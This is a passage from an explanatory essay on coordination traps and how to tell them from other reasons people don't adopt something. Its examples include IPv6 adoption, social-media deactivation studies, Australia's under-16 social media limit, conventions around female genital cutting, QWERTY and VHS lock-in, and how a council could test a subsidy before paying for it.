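A less ambitious design, which doesn't secure the whole route, has since been adopted more widely. The owner of a block of internet addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce them, and other networks can then reject false announcements. The record becomes useful once a few large networks check it. By May 2024, such records covered more than half of the routes in the internet's main address system. Securing the whole route, which needs every network along the way to take part, is still rare.

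Avramopoulos's other example is IPv6, an internet addressing system that engineers designed in the 1990s because the old one, IPv4, was going to run out of addresses. Google measured about a tenth of its users connecting over IPv6 at the start of 2016 and nearly half in 2025. Avramopoulos was therefore too pessimistic about making such changes gradually, though this one has taken decades.

Early adopters of IPv6 still needed to reach the many sites that used only IPv4. Most ran both systems side by side, and some mobile operators used equipment that translated between the two. This made it safe to adopt early, but it also means the owner of an IPv4-only site has little reason to switch, because nearly everyone can still reach the site over IPv4 or through a translator.

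## How to tell a coordination trap from other reasons for not adopting

Low adoption looks much the same from outside whatever its cause, and people who haven't adopted aren't always waiting for others to do so. The owner of an IPv4-only website that nearly everyone can still reach, for example, isn't waiting for anyone else to switch. If none of the ten farms has a radio, the farmers may be waiting for one another, but they may also dislike radios, lack the money for one or never have heard of the network. If nobody has paid for the levee, each farmer may be hoping that the others will pay.

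Farmers are in a coordination trap only if they are waiting for one another to join the radio network. They would all gain if they joined at the same time, and none would then want to leave.

### What a trap looks like

| What we should see in a trap | What this makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| People would join if enough others did | Dislike, lack of money, free riding | Copying others who seem well informed, careless answers |
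| Adoption in similar groups is close to all or nothing | Separate private tastes | A shared local cause, such as a price, a law or news |
| Adoption outlasts a temporary push | Dislike, free riding, a running cost people can't afford | Earlier ignorance, equipment already paid for, habit |

The first sign depends on how the question is worded. Suppose an interviewer asks, "If the other nine farms paid, would you?" A self-interested farmer will say yes about the radio and no about the levee. Asking "Would you like all ten of you to pay?" can't detect free riding, because the same farmer may say yes to both. A levee that everyone pays for is better for him than none.

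For the second sign, suppose each farm decides independently and has an even chance of wanting a radio. All ten farms would then make the same choice in only about one valley in 500. If most valleys have either no radios or ten, private tastes are a poor explanation, but hills that block the signal in some valleys could produce the same pattern.

Partial adoption doesn't rule out a trap either. Rohlfs's telephone network could settle at 80% of the population or at zero, and participation in Granovetter's crowds could stop at almost any level, depending on how their members' thresholds varied.

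The third sign is stronger if new people keep joining at their own expense after the push ends, as shops in India did after the cash shortage.

### Students who would pay to lose TikTok

People can also be stuck in a network they would rather not have. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much the student would need if all the other participating students at the university were also being offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much the student would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants, including themselves, to deactivate together.

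The students had reason to answer honestly, because the researchers could carry out some of the choices. An earlier version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), explains that the joint deactivation would go ahead if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. In the Instagram study, participants put the chance of this at about 45%. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for users:

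| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others were also offered money to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The average user wanted $55 to give up TikTok alone but would have paid $24 to have everyone, themselves included, leave it. Students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay even more for others to leave, which suggests that a platform can make people worse off even if they don't join it. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of such users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. The researchers found no such problem with map apps, which only 5% of people would have preferred to live without.

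Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. When money was involved, about 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's existence, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The exact size of the group that wants to escape is therefore uncertain, and a large minority of users would lose something if the platforms disappeared.

Even for users who want everyone to leave, it isn't clear that a single joint exit would last. The third question is like asking farmers whether they would like all ten to pay, so people in a prisoner's dilemma would also say yes. The second question is more informative. Suppose everyone leaving TikTok is worth 0 to the average user, and take the other answers at face value.

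| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
|---|---|---|
| Use TikTok | −24 | 39 |
| Leave | −79 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a campus that gave up TikTok together would drift back to it.

However, students answering the second question could assume that some of the others would refuse the money, and they had friends outside the study, so their answers don't give the value of an empty TikTok. If they pictured half of the other users leaving, the $16 fall in value suggests a $32 fall if everyone left, and a student would still want $23 to stay away. If they pictured only a quarter leaving, the same calculation puts the value of an empty TikTok at −$9, and the student wouldn't want to go back. A joint exit would last in the second case but not in the first, and we can't tell from the published averages which is closer to the truth.

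Bursztyn and colleagues call both cases a "product market trap", their term for when people use a product they wish didn't exist. Some of these researchers have founded Nomo, a company that arranges for groups to take breaks from social media together. Whether those groups return to their old habits after a break would be useful evidence.

### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Children who use these platforms mainly because their friends do should find them less attractive once most of their friends have left, but so far most of those friends haven't left.

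The country's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the time the limit began, and again three months later. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports these changes:

| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
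| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought children without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

About seven in ten children who had an account at the start still had one at the end. Half of those with accounts said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older.

Other researchers have found similar results. Barnes, Hall and colleagues followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026). More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but not among those aged 12 and 13. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media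 use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that, of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 surveyed in July 2026, 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created at least one.

Children's beliefs about one another changed more than their behaviour did. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed also fell, from 22.6% to 17.3%. We would expect both changes if a coordination trap were weakening. But the share of parents who worried that their child would be left out stayed at about 28%, and eSafety suggests that publicity about the law, rather than children's experience of losing accounts, may have changed people's impressions. The survey had no comparison group outside Australia to test this.

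The platforms have removed too few accounts to test what children would do without their friends there, so the small effect on use isn't evidence against a trap. A radio network with ten members would also survive losing two. For a better test, researchers could compare schools where nearly everyone lost their accounts with schools where few did, and check whether the children who lost them still wanted them back.

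### Do families cut their daughters because others do?

Female genital cutting is the removal or injury of parts of a girl's external genitalia for non-medical reasons. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie compared its most severe form with footbinding in China. He argued that both customs were marriage conventions. Parents might think cutting harmful and still fear that nobody would marry an uncut daughter. Footbinding lasted for centuries but largely ended within a generation, helped by societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie thought similar pledges could end cutting.

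His theory gave campaigners a reason to organise public declarations, at which many families announce together that they will stop. The organisation Tostan has supported such declarations in Senegal since the late 1990s. According to the University of Zurich, a declaration with enough families is meant to show that uncut daughters now have the best marriage prospects, so that the remaining families choose to stop too.

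If families cut their daughters to match their neighbours, the theory predicts that nearly every family in a community will do it or hardly any will, with a clear gap between the two kinds of community. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Sudanese state of Gezira in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* (*Science*, 2015). They didn't rely on interviews with parents, who might not have told the truth about such a sensitive issue. As Quartz's *We don't really know what motivates families to circumcise their daughters* describes, they counted girls who started the school term with henna on their feet, a local sign of recent cutting, or who said they had been cut or "purified".

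The communities didn't divide into two groups. Many had intermediate rates, and families that cut their daughters lived next to families that didn't.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which similar families all try to match the rest of their village. It is weaker evidence against a convention among families who differ. Suppose 30% of the families in a village will stop cutting whatever others do, another 30% will continue regardless, and the remaining 40% will stop once half the village has. The village can then settle with either 70% or 30% of families cutting. Neither figure is close to 0% or 100%, but the choices of the 40% still depend on one another. If the proportions vary between villages, cutting rates could fall almost anywhere.

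The same example shows how a declaration can fail. Sonja Vogt, one of the Sudan researchers, warned that declarations may only bring together families who were already inclined to stop. In this village, 30% of families could sign a declaration without changing anyone else's behaviour. If another 20% from the middle group signed, the rest of that group would follow, though the last 30% would still need persuading for other reasons.

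A village may also be the wrong group to study. *Elites, Exit Options, and Social Barriers to Norm Change* (2015) notes that groups that practise cutting generally regard it as required by their culture. If two ethnic groups share a village and seldom marry each other, one could cut all its daughters and the other none. A study of the village as a whole would find a middling rate and miss the two strong conventions. Families may also care about acceptance by people other than future husbands. In Senegal and the Gambia, Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues (2011) found that cutting helped young women gain the support of older women who had been cut.

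Changing what families want may therefore matter as much as changing what they expect of one another. In Burkina Faso, where the government has campaigned against cutting, women now dislike the practice much more than women in neighbouring Mali do, even in generations where women in the two countries were about equally likely to have been cut. Efferson, Fehr and colleagues (2016) also focused on attitudes in *Gently Prodding the Cultural Evolution of Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting*, describing them as deeply embedded and hard to change.

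Declarations may still work. Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar that the Sudan study hadn't tested any interventions, so it couldn't show which was most effective. To find out whether declarations work, researchers would have to follow families who didn't sign one and see whether they stopped cutting at a higher rate than similar families elsewhere.

### Keyboards and video recorders

Economists have had a similar argument about technology lock-in, in which people keep using an inferior technology because everyone else does. The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard its standard example in 1985. Early typewriter makers chose the layout partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Once touch typing spread, typists learned the layout that most offices used, and offices bought the machines that most typists knew. QWERTY therefore survived long after the jamming problem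 was gone. David cited US Navy tests of a rival layout, which August Dvorak had patented in 1936. In those tests, the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis replied in 1990 that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. They preferred a 1956 government test in which typists who switched to Dvorak's layout took more than 25 days to regain their old speed. After that, they improved less with practice than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. If this is right, an office that kept QWERTY wasn't in a coordination trap, because switching wouldn't have been worthwhile even if every other office had switched.

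Farrell and Klemperer ask separately whether QWERTY was a good choice when the market settled on it and whether switching would be worthwhile today. They also point out that early adopters have too much influence over which technology wins, since later users have to live with their choice. A market can therefore end up with a technology that later users regret, even if replacing it now would not be worthwhile.

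Today's keyboard users hardly need to coordinate. Most computers let people switch to the Dvorak layout in the settings, without a new machine or anyone else's agreement, yet few have done so. The time it takes to relearn typing, a small or doubtful gain in speed, and ignorance of the alternative are more likely reasons than fear that others won't follow. An organiser who paid a million people to switch for a month would have no reason to expect the next million to switch unpaid.

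Video recorders are a better example of people needing to choose the same thing. VHS and Betamax used incompatible cassettes, so owners wanted the format that their friends and the rental shops had. Sangin Park (2004) concluded that the larger VHS network explained most of its lead over Betamax in American sales during the 1980s. Yet he found no irreversible critical mass, a point after which nothing could have changed the outcome.

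Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that lock-in is rare because people find ways around it. Small groups can bargain, and firms can coordinate large groups or connect rival networks so that users don't all have to choose the same one. For example, he notes that the European Commission expected Microsoft's Media Player to dominate its market, but competition from Adobe's Flash Player and Apple's iTunes proved that prediction wrong. Like Liebowitz and Margolis, he sets aside cases where people chose reasonably and only later learned of something better. They consider lock-in serious only if somebody could have recognised and corrected it.

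Spulber is right to ask anyone who alleges lock-in to name the better technology and explain why users can't organise a switch to it. But the rapid innovation he points to is weak evidence that no traps exist, because a good technology that never found enough users may leave little trace. Firms also don't always want to connect their networks. Bursztyn and colleagues note that X has limited how well its service works with Instagram and LinkedIn, which gives its users another reason to stay. And as with the radio network, users may be able to coordinate easily when the cost is low but not when it is high.

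### Testing before paying

Suppose a council pays the farms' costs for one year to get adoption started. It spends 2 on each of the ten farms, or 20 in all.

| Why no farm took part before | Farms taking part in the paid year | Farms taking part in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Each was waiting for others to join the radio network | 10 | 10 |
| None had heard of the radio network | 10 | 10 |
| Each values the radio at only 1 a year | 10 | 0 |
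| Each was leaving mosquito spraying to the others | 10 | 0 |

The council would see full participation in the first year in every case, so the number of people who accept a subsidy is almost useless for working out why they hadn't adopted before. Where the farms hadn't heard of the radio, a leaflet might have been enough. Where they value it at only 1, the council has spent 20 to provide benefits worth 10. With mosquito spraying, the money is well spent because it buys benefits worth 100, but the council will have to pay again next year or find some other way to enforce the spraying.

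An assurance contract would be a cheaper first test. The council could explain the radio to every farm and ask each for a deposit of 2, refundable if fewer than six sign. If only one or two sign after a thorough explanation, it becomes more likely that the farmers dislike the radio or lack the money. The test isn't conclusive, because a farmer who is sure that nobody else will sign may not bother either. Asking those who refused whether they expected their neighbours to sign would help to distinguish that reason from dislike or lack of money.

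If the deposits look promising, the council could try the subsidy in a few valleys chosen at random before extending it to all of them. Subsidizing two valleys would cost 40, compared with 200 for ten. The council should then stop paying and compare those valleys with the others a year or two later. The farms that matter most are those that keep paying their own fees and those that join after the subsidy has ended.

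A one-off push is justified if people who understand the proposal and can afford to take part will commit their own money on condition that others do too. The push must also be large enough to take the group past its critical mass, and the members needed to keep it there must gain more by staying than by leaving. If they would gain more by leaving, as with the levee, the group needs a lasting agreement instead.

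Promoting something people don't value wastes money and can also make it harder to get them to adopt something useful later. If the council pays for a radio network that farmers don't value, it will collapse as soon as the payments end. When somebody later offers a radio they do want, the farmers may remember the collapse and expect their neighbours to drop out again.
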